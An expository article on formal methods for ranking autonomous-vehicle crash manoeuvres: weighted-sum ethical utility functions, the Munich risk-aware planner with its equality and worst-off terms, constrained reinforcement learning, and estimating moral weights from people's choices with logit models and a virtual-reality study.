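# Formal moral orderings for autonomous vehicle dilemmas: ethical utility functions, Tversky-type choice rules and priority orderings

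## The crash choice as a ranking problem

An autonomous vehicle dilemma is a traffic situation in which every manoeuvre open to a self-driving car puts somebody at risk. What the car does depends on software that engineers wrote or trained. Poszler (2024) points out in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that companies have to program such decisions in advance and thereby decide what counts as a fair distribution of risk in traffic. The same is true of routine decisions, such as how much distance the car keeps from other road users.

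Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have proposed formal methods for ranking a car's options from morally better to worse. These methods differ considerably, but they share a small body of theory about rankings, and all are applied at the same point in the car's software.

### What a planner does

That point is the planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. The open-source planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) shows the pattern in four steps.

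1. The planner generates many candidate trajectories (paths, with the speeds along them) and calculates for each one the risk to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the candidates into four validity levels. A candidate that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if nothing better is available.
3. It calculates a cost for each candidate in the highest level that has any.
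4. It executes the candidate with the lowest cost, and a moment later starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are heading. The harm is a number between 0 and 1 that tracks the chance of an injury graded MAIS3+, meaning serious or worse on a standard medical scale. Geisslinger and his co-authors fitted that number to American crash records, using the masses and speeds of the colliding parties, the angle of impact and the area hit.

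Commercial systems rely more heavily on learned networks but divide the work in a similar way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi system in which one component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Waymo (2026) still presents the system as pairing fast sensor processing with a slower model that reasons about unusual scenes. Nobody needs to write down a table of moral weights for such a system. Engineers train the network on examples of driving and on rewards and penalties in simulation, and any ranking it has is implicit in the result. Tesla took this approach partly to avoid having to write values down. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said of the company's older, explicit code that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding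 AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that an agent has to act, and that by acting it prefers one outcome to another, explicitly or implicitly. A car that brakes when it could have swerved has ranked braking at least as high as swerving. One such choice reveals little, because it does not show how the rejected manoeuvres compare with each other. An observer would need a long and consistent run of choices to reconstruct the full ordering.

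*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tests in simulation how much the ranking matters. The same planner ran through 683 scenarios, seven times each. The runs differed in whose risk the planner minimised (the car's own, that of the other road users, or the average of both) and in how uncertain the other road users were about the car's movements (low, moderate or high). In one scenario, with moderate uncertainty, the car has to turn left at a T-junction. When the planner counted only the car's own risk, the car pulled out ahead of an approaching vehicle; under either of the other settings it stopped and let the vehicle pass. Across all scenarios, switching from the car's own risk to the average raised the risk cost to the car by roughly 7 to 9 per cent and lowered it for each other road user by 8 to 22 per cent. Minimising only other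 people's risk produced the worst total, because it put so much risk on the car. The percentages deserve some caution, as the researchers set the levels of uncertainty by hand. It is harder to dispute that changing the ordering changed the manoeuvre, since the car and the traffic were the same.

### From the trolley problem to risk management

Public debate came to this question through a thought experiment. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later added variants, including one in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Many people who would divert the tram refuse to push the man, although the death counts are the same, so counting deaths alone cannot reproduce how they rank the options. *According to Whose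 Morals?* (2025), a study of the law and ethics of self-driving cars, credits Patrick Lin with moving the thought experiment from trams to cars. In 2016 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan brought it into experimental psychology with *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which reported six online studies about cars that must either run over pedestrians or sacrifice their own passenger.

Critics have steadily objected to the trolley framing because real emergencies rarely offer exactly two options, nobody can be sure in advance who will get hurt, and true dilemmas seem to be very rare. *According to Whose Morals?* reports these objections but keeps the thought experiment as a way of bringing moral beliefs into the open. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that the fixation on trolleys keeps experts from seeing other design choices, in the mathematics of how these vehicles learn,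 that matter far more morally. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a different reply from a Stanford researcher, who holds that the existing social contract around driving should simply apply to automated vehicles. This is attractive where one party has plainly broken the rules, but it is less clear how it would settle a choice between two lawful manoeuvres that endanger different people.

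The most developed alternative treats the crash choice as a problem of risk management. For each manoeuvre, the planner multiplies the severity of each possible bad outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then compares the totals across manoeuvres. A trolley case is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Geisslinger et al. adopt this view, and ask how much risk each person bears rather than who lives and who dies. They cite a European Commission expert group that also regards dilemmas as a limit case of risk management.

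Treating the crash choice as a ranking problem has several advantages. It can account for uncertainty in sensor data and predictions, and it allows intermediate manoeuvres, such as swerving part of the way in case the pedestrian jumps clear. It always yields a recommendation, whereas conflicting rules may yield none. It also guards against some reckless choices. A car strictly required to avoid hitting other vehicles might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escape, even when braking would make the collision minor. After a crash, investigators can retrace the calculation and adjust it.

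Risk management also raises the ethical question in ordinary driving. In 2014, Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson obtained a patent for a car that, when travelling between a large truck and a small car, moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. A crash with the small car would probably do less damage, so the total risk falls. Over millions of miles, however, small-car drivers would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though none of them agreed to this.

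This last example shows the limits of the approach. A planner that minimises total harm would, if it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, hit the one wearing a helmet, and many people find that unfair. Multiplying probability by severity also hides differences. A 10 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.2 counts as a risk of 0.02, twice as much as a 1 per cent chance of the worst possible harm, but someone could reasonably fear the second more. Risk management supplies the planner with probabilities and severities, but how to combine them into a ranking remains a moral question.

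### An example with three manoeuvres

In an invented case, a pedestrian steps into the road too close for the car to stop. The planner has narrowed its options to three, which differ in their attributes, meaning their morally relevant features. The figures are invented probabilities of serious injury.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Occupant | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | lawful |
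| B: swerve to the barrier | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | lawful |
| C: cross the solid line | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | unlawful |

Each manoeuvre is worse than each of the others in at least one column. Swerving to the barrier spares the pedestrian most of the danger but transfers much of it to the occupant. Crossing the line protects both, but breaks a traffic rule and endangers a cyclist who was in no danger before. Ranking the three therefore requires a way to resolve conflicts between attributes.

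### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

A moral ordering is a relation that holds between two options when one is morally at least as good as the other. If B is at least as good as A but not the reverse, B is better; if each is at least as good as the other, they tie. An ordering is complete if any two options can be compared. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out both conditions for a person's preferences, and the same formal definitions apply to moral betterness.

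According to the encyclopedia, whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a record of choice, and some choice is inevitable, completeness holds automatically. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, completeness need not hold. The car will carry out either B or C, but it may be that neither is morally better and that they are not equally good either. Some theorists therefore work with orderings that leave certain pairs unranked.

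The manoeuvres in the table above can illustrate how transitivity fails. Suppose an observer compares two manoeuvres at a time, on whichever attribute strikes her most. She might prefer B to A because of the pedestrian's risk, C to B because of the occupant, and A to C because of the solid line. Each judgement is sensible, but together they form a cycle, so whichever manoeuvre the car carries out, she thinks another one is better. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that when different features are salient in different comparisons, there is no reason to expect transitivity. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that how good a fully described option is should not depend on the option it is compared with. A cycle is also a practical problem for a planner, because it leaves no best candidate.

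An ordering of a finite set of options is complete and transitive if and only if some function u represents it. This means that u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. In the moral case, u is an ethical utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for morally better options.

One can construct u by giving each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If someone ranks B above C and C above A, then B gets 3, C gets 2 and A gets 1. By transitivity, a better option is at least as good as everything a worse option is at least as good as, so its count cannot be lower. By completeness, the better option is also at least as good as itself, which the worse one is not, so its count is higher. The result is restricted to finite sets because some orderings of infinitely many options have no utility function.

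The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent the same ordering as 3, 2 and 1, as long as B still has the highest number and A the lowest. The utility function is unique only up to an increasing transformation, meaning any change to the numbers that preserves their order. We can use it to determine which option is better, but not by how much, so the information is ordinal. Cardinal information also includes the size of the differences.

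Ordinal information is enough only when the outcome of each option is known, and a car has to choose under uncertainty. Suppose an emergency has three possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best: a pedestrian is seriously injured, a pedestrian suffers a minor injury, or nobody is hurt. One manoeuvre is certain to cause the minor injury, while another carries an even chance of serious injury or no injury. A gamble like the second is usually valued by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

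| Utilities of worst, middle and best | Sure middle outcome | Even gamble | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| the same, squared: 0, 0.25, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | the gamble wins |
| square roots: 0, 0.71, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | the sure outcome wins |

All three rows have the same ranking of outcomes, but each results in a different instruction to the car. An engineer who knows only that no injury is better than a minor one, and a minor one is better than a serious one, has no basis for choosing between the rows.

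Cardinal utility closes this gap. The standard way to obtain it, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. The worst outcome is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The person judging then compares the middle outcome with gambles between these two, at different probabilities, until they find one that is exactly as good. If that gamble gives the best outcome a probability of 3/4, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.75. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but once they are chosen, the person's judgments determine every other utility. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same middle outcome would have a utility of 4.

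The method requires judgements about gambles to satisfy further conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Poole and Mackworth list four, one of which is that replacing an outcome in a gamble with another that is no worse never makes the gamble worse. The method also yields a scale for only one judge at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such utilities cannot be compared between people without further assumptions, so a designer could not simply add the pedestrian's utility to the occupant's. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this difficulty by measuring everyone's expected injury on the same scale and ignoring age and gender. That decision is defensible, but it is a moral one that does not follow from any theorem about utility.

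### Three families of models

The proposals for ranking manoeuvres fall roughly into three families. Ethical utility functions combine all the attributes of a manoeuvre into one number, usually a weighted sum, so enough safety for one person can make up for some danger to another. Tversky-type rules compare options attribute by attribute, and may ignore small differences or discard an option that lacks a single desired feature. They draw on the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on how people choose between options with several attributes. "Tversky-type" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established school or standard vehicle model, and it doesn't refer to prospect theory, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of gains and losses. Priority orderings rank the attributes or the rules of the road, and consider a lower-ranked one only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. Actual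 planners can combine these approaches. The planner by Geisslinger and his co-authors adds up costs to compare trajectories within a validity level, but always ranks a trajectory in a higher level above one in a lower level, whatever their costs.

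## Scoring manoeuvres with an ethical utility function

The simplest ethical utility function adds up the harm that a manoeuvre is likely to do. For a manoeuvre a, it has the form

U(a) = −Σ w_i · p_i(a) · h_i(a) − penalties

The sum runs over the people the manoeuvre could injure. The probability p_i(a) is the chance that person i suffers a collision if the car carries out manoeuvre a. The severity h_i(a) is the harm that collision would do, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible injury. The weight w_i sets how much person i's expected harm counts. Penalties are deductions for morally relevant features other than injuries, such as a broken traffic rule. Engineers usually drop the minus signs and call the result a cost, so the best manoeuvre has the lowest cost.

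Such a rule is compensatory, and enough safety can make up even for a breach of the law.

### What adding up assumes

Adding the terms makes sense only if the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others, a condition decision theorists call preferential independence. The formula builds this in, because any term that two manoeuvres share cancels out when we compare them. Under the formula, if it is acceptable to add 0.10 to the occupant's risk in order to take 0.10 off the pedestrian's, it remains so whether or not a cyclist is also in danger, and whether or not the car is on the wrong side of a solid line.

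The last of these is doubtful. Someone could reasonably hold that occupants should bear more of the risk when their car has broken a rule. Her trade-off between pedestrian and occupant risk would then depend on legality, and no fixed set of weights would reproduce her judgements. Conversely, a classic theorem of decision analysis shows that, with three or more attributes and under some technical conditions, an ordering that satisfies preferential independence throughout has an additive representation. Objections to additive scoring are therefore often objections to independence.

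The formula also requires one scale for harms to different people. Injury scales make this plausible for bodily harm, but it is much harder to place a traffic offence on the same scale.

### How much rests on one weight

The three manoeuvres from the earlier example show what the weights do. Their probabilities all concern serious injury, so we can set every severity to 1. We can also set every weight to 1.

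| Manoeuvre | Summed risk | With a penalty of 0.10 for breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.30 + 0 + 0.02 = 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B: swerve to the barrier | 0.05 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C: cross the solid line | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17 | 0.27 |

The car crosses the line unless the penalty exceeds 0.08, in which case it swerves to the barrier and the occupant's risk is ten times higher. A designer's choice between 0.07 and 0.09 therefore changes how the car behaves in this situation.

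A penalty of 0.10 means that crossing a solid line is as bad as adding ten percentage points to somebody's chance of serious injury. Few people would accept that in general, but they might still prefer B here because crossing the line endangers a cyclist who was in no danger before. A designer with this view could drop the penalty and raise the cyclist's weight instead. B again ranks above C once that weight exceeds 1.8. The two designers would disagree in most other situations, but their choice in this one doesn't reveal which method each used.

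The choice is just as sensitive to the other weights. If we keep the penalty at 0.10 and raise the occupant's weight from 1 to slightly more than 1.11, C becomes the best option again. If we instead lower the pedestrian's weight below 0.72, braking in lane does. Each of the three manoeuvres is therefore optimal for some set of weights within 30 per cent of equality. The function can still be useful, but a score of 0.25 against 0.27 does little to justify a choice by itself. A designer should also report how far each weight can move before the choice changes.

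### How the Munich planner estimates risk

The most thoroughly documented planner of this kind is an open-source one that Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Geisslinger describes and tests it in more detail in his 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*.

Every tenth of a second, the planner generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds. It varies the car's sideways position and speed at the end of that period and joins each end state to the present one with a smooth curve. Its neural network predicts each other road user's most likely position at every moment, with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner calculates the collision probability by summing the part of that distribution within the space the car would occupy.

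Geisslinger acknowledges two limitations of this estimate. It covers only uncertainty about where other people will go, not errors in detecting them or locating the car itself. The bell curves also assign some probability to places off the road that a vehicle cannot reach, which makes the collision probabilities on the road too low.

The harm estimate starts from the change in speed that a crash would impose on each party. For road user A colliding with B, this is

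Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A logistic curve then converts the change in speed into a harm value:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ Δv − c_area))

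One set of coefficients fitted to the American crash records covers people inside vehicles, and another covers pedestrians and cyclists. In the records, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the other side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger removed this bias by making the impact areas symmetrical.

The risk to each road user varies along the trajectory. The planner keeps only the highest value for each one, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent.

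### Who bears the risk

A sum of these risks does not depend on who bears them. Geisslinger illustrates the problem with two people and two options. In option A, one person has a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible, and the other is safe. In option B, each has a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6. Option A has the lower total risk, 0.5 against 0.6, yet many people would prefer B, which shares the risk and avoids the worst outcome.

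The Munich researchers replied by adding terms for distribution. For n road users with risks R_i, the risk cost has four parts:

- **Total risk**, J_B, is the average of all the R_i.
- **Equality**, J_E, is the average absolute difference between the risks of two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **The worst-off**, J_M, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. An exponent scales it down to the size of the other terms, which include the usually low probabilities.
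- **Responsibility**, J_R, is the sum of r_i · R_i, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far road user i is responsible for the risk.

The planner combines them as

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The responsibility term is subtracted, so a road user's risk counts at only 1 − r_i of its normal weight in the total. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds. Road users bear some responsibility if they break a traffic rule, and drivers do if they run into the vehicle ahead. Motorised road users always bear a little, in proportion to the danger their mass adds to traffic. The researchers do not specify exact values.

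Applied to the three manoeuvres, without a rule penalty, the terms come out as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Equality | Worst-off (before scaling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.107 | 0.200 | 1 |
| B: swerve to the barrier | 0.083 | 0.133 | 1 |
| C: cross the solid line | 0.057 | 0.053 | 1 |

The worst-off term makes no difference here, because every manoeuvre could seriously injure someone. The equality term favours C, which spreads the danger most evenly. On this averaged scale, the earlier penalty of 0.10 becomes 0.033, and B has a lower total risk than C (0.083 against 0.090). C ranks first again if the equality weight is more than one twelfth of the weight on total risk.

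So the reply works in that a cost function can take distribution into account, but it gives up the independence that justified adding. The cost is still a weighted sum of four terms, but no longer a sum over people. Suppose that total risk and equality have equal weight, and that there are two ways of dividing risk between a pedestrian and an occupant while a cyclist is nearby.

| Cyclist's risk | Pedestrian 0.10, occupant 0.10 | Pedestrian 0.02, occupant 0.11 | Better |
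|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cost 0.133 | cost 0.117 | the second |
| 0.10 | cost 0.100 | cost 0.137 | the first |

The cyclist faces the same risk under both options in each row, yet the level of that risk determines which option is better. An egalitarian may welcome this, since inequality depends on everyone in the distribution. The worst-off term violates independence more severely, because it stays the same when any harm other than the greatest is reduced.

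The first column of costs shows a more serious problem. When the cyclist's risk rises from 0 to 0.10 and nobody else's changes, the cost falls from 0.133 to 0.100. The function therefore scores an outcome as better when one person is worse off and nobody benefits, which is the basis of the levelling-down objection to equality. Raising the lowest risk by a small amount d adds w_B · d/n to the cost through the total and removes 2 · w_E · d/n through the equality term, so the cost falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

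Responsibility makes this more likely, because it shrinks the first of those amounts to w_B · (1 − r_i) · d/n. The researchers kept r_i below 1 so that endangering a responsible road user would never lower the cost, but this safeguard covers only the total-risk and responsibility terms. With weights of 0.53 on total risk and 0.12 on equality, which Geisslinger later adopted, the cost falls when the risk to the lowest-risk person rises, if that person is more than about 55 per cent responsible. It is unclear how often a real trajectory would raise that person's risk without affecting anyone else. A designer can prevent the cost from falling in this way by keeping the equality weight low enough.

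Squaring each person's risk before adding also meets the objection, and it keeps the sum over people. Geisslinger's option A then scores 0.25 and option B 0.18, so B ranks as the better option, and raising anyone's risk always worsens a manoeuvre's score. However, risk no longer counts in proportion to probability, so halving the chance of an injury cuts its contribution to the score by three quarters.

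Averaging does not change how the candidates rank on total risk in a given scene, since n is the same for all of them, but it gives each person's risk less weight against speed when more people are present. A pedestrian's risk of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the average when only she and the car are present, and 0.001 when there are ten road users. The researchers average so that the balance between the terms does not shift with the number of people. This is a reasonable aim, but averaging also means that, all else being equal, the car will give up less speed for her sake on a busy street.

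### The cap and the weights

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, which limits how far gains in speed or comfort can compensate for risk. If every candidate exceeds that cap, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. Geisslinger illustrates this with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. The car overtakes when there is no cap, because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the risk, but stays behind when the cap is one in ten million, even though it has no programmed rule about overtaking.

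Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their published simulations, as an example. For his dissertation, Geisslinger averaged the answers of 247 people to an online survey, which gave weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Most participants were young men, and most came from Germany. Geisslinger notes that an average is a compromise between different views, not a consensus. Others have also modelled public preferences for this purpose, including Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*.

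The survey determined only the relative weights of the parts of the risk cost. Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed and lane position by experiment, as part of a baseline planner, and then kept it fixed. Yet this weight determines how much danger the car accepts to arrive on time, which is arguably the more important moral question in ordinary driving.

### What the simulations found

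Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. The table gives the total harm from all collisions, with each harm measured on the 0-to-1 scale. Harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, is also counted in the column for others.

| What the planner minimises | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to others | Of which vulnerable | Total |
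|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| The car's own risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| The worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner cuts total harm by almost half. The combined planner lowers the total only slightly further, but less than half as much harm falls on vulnerable road users. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car. However, people in other vehicles appear to take on more of the harm than the car's own occupants, since harm to them rises from 3.16 to 4.23, while harm to the occupants rises by only 0.51.

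The comparison with total risk alone is more relevant to the objection about distribution. Adding the equality and worst-off terms reduced harm to vulnerable road users from 1.58 to 1.50 and raised total harm from 14.90 to 15.21. A single collision can add as much as 1 for each person involved, so one crash could account for either difference. At the survey's weights, the distribution terms added very little to what a plain sum achieved. Equality on its own protected vulnerable road users best, but it greatly increased harm to the car's occupants. The worst-off term on its own did hardly better than ignoring risk.

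One reason may be that the principles usually select similar trajectories. Geisslinger found the differences hard to notice when watching a single scenario. In some scenarios, though, the planned positions two seconds ahead were more than ten metres apart on average. Those few cases are where the weights matter, and aggregate results over 2,000 scenarios will mostly hide them.

Adding the cap to the combined planner helped more than the distribution terms did. Total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00 with a cap of one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 when Geisslinger tightened the cap to one in a million. He attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows down or stops. The fixed paths also prevented him from testing the responsibility term, which makes sense only if other road users can react.

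The results also changed between versions of the work. In the earlier simulations with equal weights, the ethical and selfish planners did similar amounts of harm to other road users, although the ethical one exposed them to less calculated risk. The researchers blamed inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both are good reasons to treat the totals as a demonstration that the planner works rather than a forecast for real roads.

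### The same idea in other systems

Designers can also put an ethical utility function in other parts of a car's software, and it can cover much more than injuries. In *Modeling ethical and operational preferences in automated driving systems* (*Decision Analysis*, 2022), Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua treat the problem as multicriteria decision analysis, the study of choices between options with several attributes. They consider the preferences of governments, manufacturers and passengers, and draw on literature about topics including the value of a statistical life, equality, comfort, fuel economy and corporate reputation.

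In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, the same three researchers, Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), show where such a function would be used. They describe a car that drives itself under certain conditions and uses expected utility to choose its driving mode and to warn the driver. The calculation accounts for the road ahead, the driver's state and how well the driver would be likely to intervene. They plot how utility changes with, for instance, the chance of a puddle after a clean stretch of road. The function can be designed to promote social welfare or the driver's survival. They leave that moral question open and propose a set of ready-made utility models from which designers, owners and policymakers could choose.

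This openness is useful because it lets people dispute the weights. It also makes independence harder to defend. If comfort or fuel economy belongs to the same weighted sum as injury, a large enough gain in either will offset some additional risk to a pedestrian. The Munich planner also allows such trade-offs below its cap.

Model predictive control applies the scoring more directly to the vehicle's control inputs. The controller repeatedly calculates the best sequence of inputs over a short period ahead, carries out the first part and recalculates. *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (Németh, 2023) reviews earlier work in which ethical principles, such as minimising harm, shape the objective that the controller optimises. Some controllers rank the objectives in strict order of priority instead of adding them. Németh's own controller produces a steering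 angle and a speed profile. It draws on Protestant ethics and emphasises clear rules and predictable motion to strengthen trust.

Németh illustrates the method in simulated scenarios. These can show that a car can carry out manoeuvres in line with a given ethical concept, but not that the concept is right, and he regards choosing it as a human decision. He also reports that people's preferences vary between following rules and minimising harm, which is a difficulty for cost-based approaches in general. A single cost function with fixed weights will therefore misrepresent some of those preferences.

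Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, moves the weights into training. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the Munich terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, but leave out responsibility. They keep this ethical cost separate from an ordinary driving reward. The training method seeks the policy with the highest expected reward J whose expected ethical cost D stays within a limit η. It does so by maximising

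J − λ (D − η)

while λ, which is never negative, rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The multiplier λ is an exchange rate between driving performance and ethical risk, much like the weight that Geisslinger set by hand. Here the designer chooses the limit and the training process finds the rate.

The driving reward still contains moral weights when it is separated from the ethical cost. Li and Okhrin give the software 25 points for reaching its destination and deduct 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. This reward therefore penalises leaving the road as heavily as hitting a pedestrian. The ethical cost, which treats all road users equally, has to correct for that.

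Because D is an average over many drives, a policy can satisfy the limit and still impose a high risk on someone in a rare situation. The Munich cap, by contrast, applies to every trajectory the planner considers. Rare situations also make training harder, because the ethical cost is close to zero most of the time. Li and Okhrin therefore make the software revisit the experiences it can learn most from, including the few dangerous ones.

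They trained and tested the system in a simulator with traffic that Waymo had recorded in six American cities, which is more realistic than hand-written scenarios. They report that the system reduced ethical risk compared with other methods while maintaining driving performance. But the training was meant to reduce ethical risk, so a lower value shows that the method optimises its cost function well. It does not show that the cost function ranks manoeuvres correctly, because the result would look equally good if the weights were wrong.

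## Estimating moral weights from people's choices

Geisslinger took some of the weights in his ethical utility function from a survey and set others by experiment. Another method is to show people possible outcomes whose attributes the researcher varies, ask which they prefer, and infer the weights from their choices. Transport economists call this a discrete choice experiment and have long used it to find out how travellers trade journey time against cost. Gros and colleagues prefer this method to asking people directly how much each attribute matters, since people often struggle to say.

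### How choices become weights

The usual statistical tool is the logit model, the most common random utility model. It assumes that random noise disturbs the utility of each option, and that a person chooses whichever option then comes out highest. The noise covers inattention, changes of mind and anything else the researcher didn't measure. Under a standard assumption about its distribution, the probability that someone chooses a over b is

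P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

| Utility gap between a and b | Probability of choosing a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The logit model's choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the probabilities. For paired comparisons, the model is also called the Bradley–Terry model. With three or more options, it can mispredict choices when two options are nearly identical, a problem that Tversky's elimination rule avoids.

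The researcher writes U as a weighted sum of attributes and estimates the weights by finding those that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose people compare two of the manoeuvres from the earlier example, braking in lane (A) and swerving to the barrier (B). Swerving lowers the pedestrian's risk by 0.25 and raises the occupant's by 0.18. With a weight of 7.6 on the pedestrian's risk and 5 on the occupant's, B's utility is higher by 7.6 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.18 = 1, so the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose it. But a weight of 4 on the pedestrian's risk and none on the occupant's predicts the same percentage. The researcher can tell these two sets of weights apart only by varying the risks over many scenarios.

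The model can also be tested. If B's utility is 1 higher than A's, and the utility of a third manoeuvre, C, is 1 higher than B's, then C's utility is 2 higher than A's, and people should prefer C to A 88 per cent of the time. If they preferred C only half the time, no assignment of one utility to each manoeuvre would fit their choices.

The size of the estimated weights depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose the same people, with the same moral views, answer in a hurry and the noise doubles. Only 62 per cent now choose B, and the best-fitting weights fall from 7.6 and 5 to 3.8 and 2.5, because the formula has no separate term for the amount of noise. The ratio between the weights stays at about 1.5, so researchers can compare ratios between studies, but not sizes. A planner that uses only these weights would also rank the manoeuvres in the same order either way. The size matters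 when a designer adds the estimated weights to terms from another source, such as a penalty for driving slowly.

A car that maximises utility using such weights will choose B every time, even though people chose it 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent may have been expressing a considered disagreement. The estimates also contain cardinal information, but it comes from how consistently people choose, not from how they judge gambles, so a gap of 2 is not necessarily worth twice as much risk as a gap of 1.

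### Values of life in a virtual car

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles emerged from fog, one in each lane unless a lane was left empty, and participants used the arrow keys to choose a lane. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. Participants had four seconds to decide in the slow condition and one second in the fast one, and each did nine trials per condition. After four participants were excluded, 909 trials remained in each condition.

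The researchers compared three logit models to test whether a single value for each obstacle, a value of life, could account for the choices. The pairing model has a separate parameter for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it can represent cycles. The obstacle model gives each obstacle one value. The category model has only five values, for an empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups. All three also include terms for the lane and the car's starting position. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices held out from fitting.

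| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, slow | Accuracy, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that one-dimensional values of life describe these decisions well. This holds for their data, but the test was fairly easy. Many trials set a person against an object or an animal, where most people agree. Three of the excluded participants had chosen against the model's prediction in more than half of their trials, and removing them can only help the model. The pairing model had about six trials for each pair, too few to reveal a real cycle. It did produce a cycle in the slow condition, with the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat, but this may well be noise.

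A single scale may miss some of the preferences people show when they choose between two particular obstacles. The obstacle model assigned a man a value of 2.12 and a woman 1.79, so it predicted that participants would sacrifice the man 42 per cent of the time. They sacrificed him in four of the five direct comparisons, but the researchers warn against making much of so few trials.

The most useful result for a designer is that finer distinctions, such as that between a boy and a man, added little to the predictions. The boy's value was 2.76, which implies a 65.5 per cent chance that a participant would save him rather than the man. Yet the category model, which treats all single people alike, predicted choices almost as well and did better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The researchers had expected the more detailed model to do better, and they still think a larger study would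 find an effect of age.

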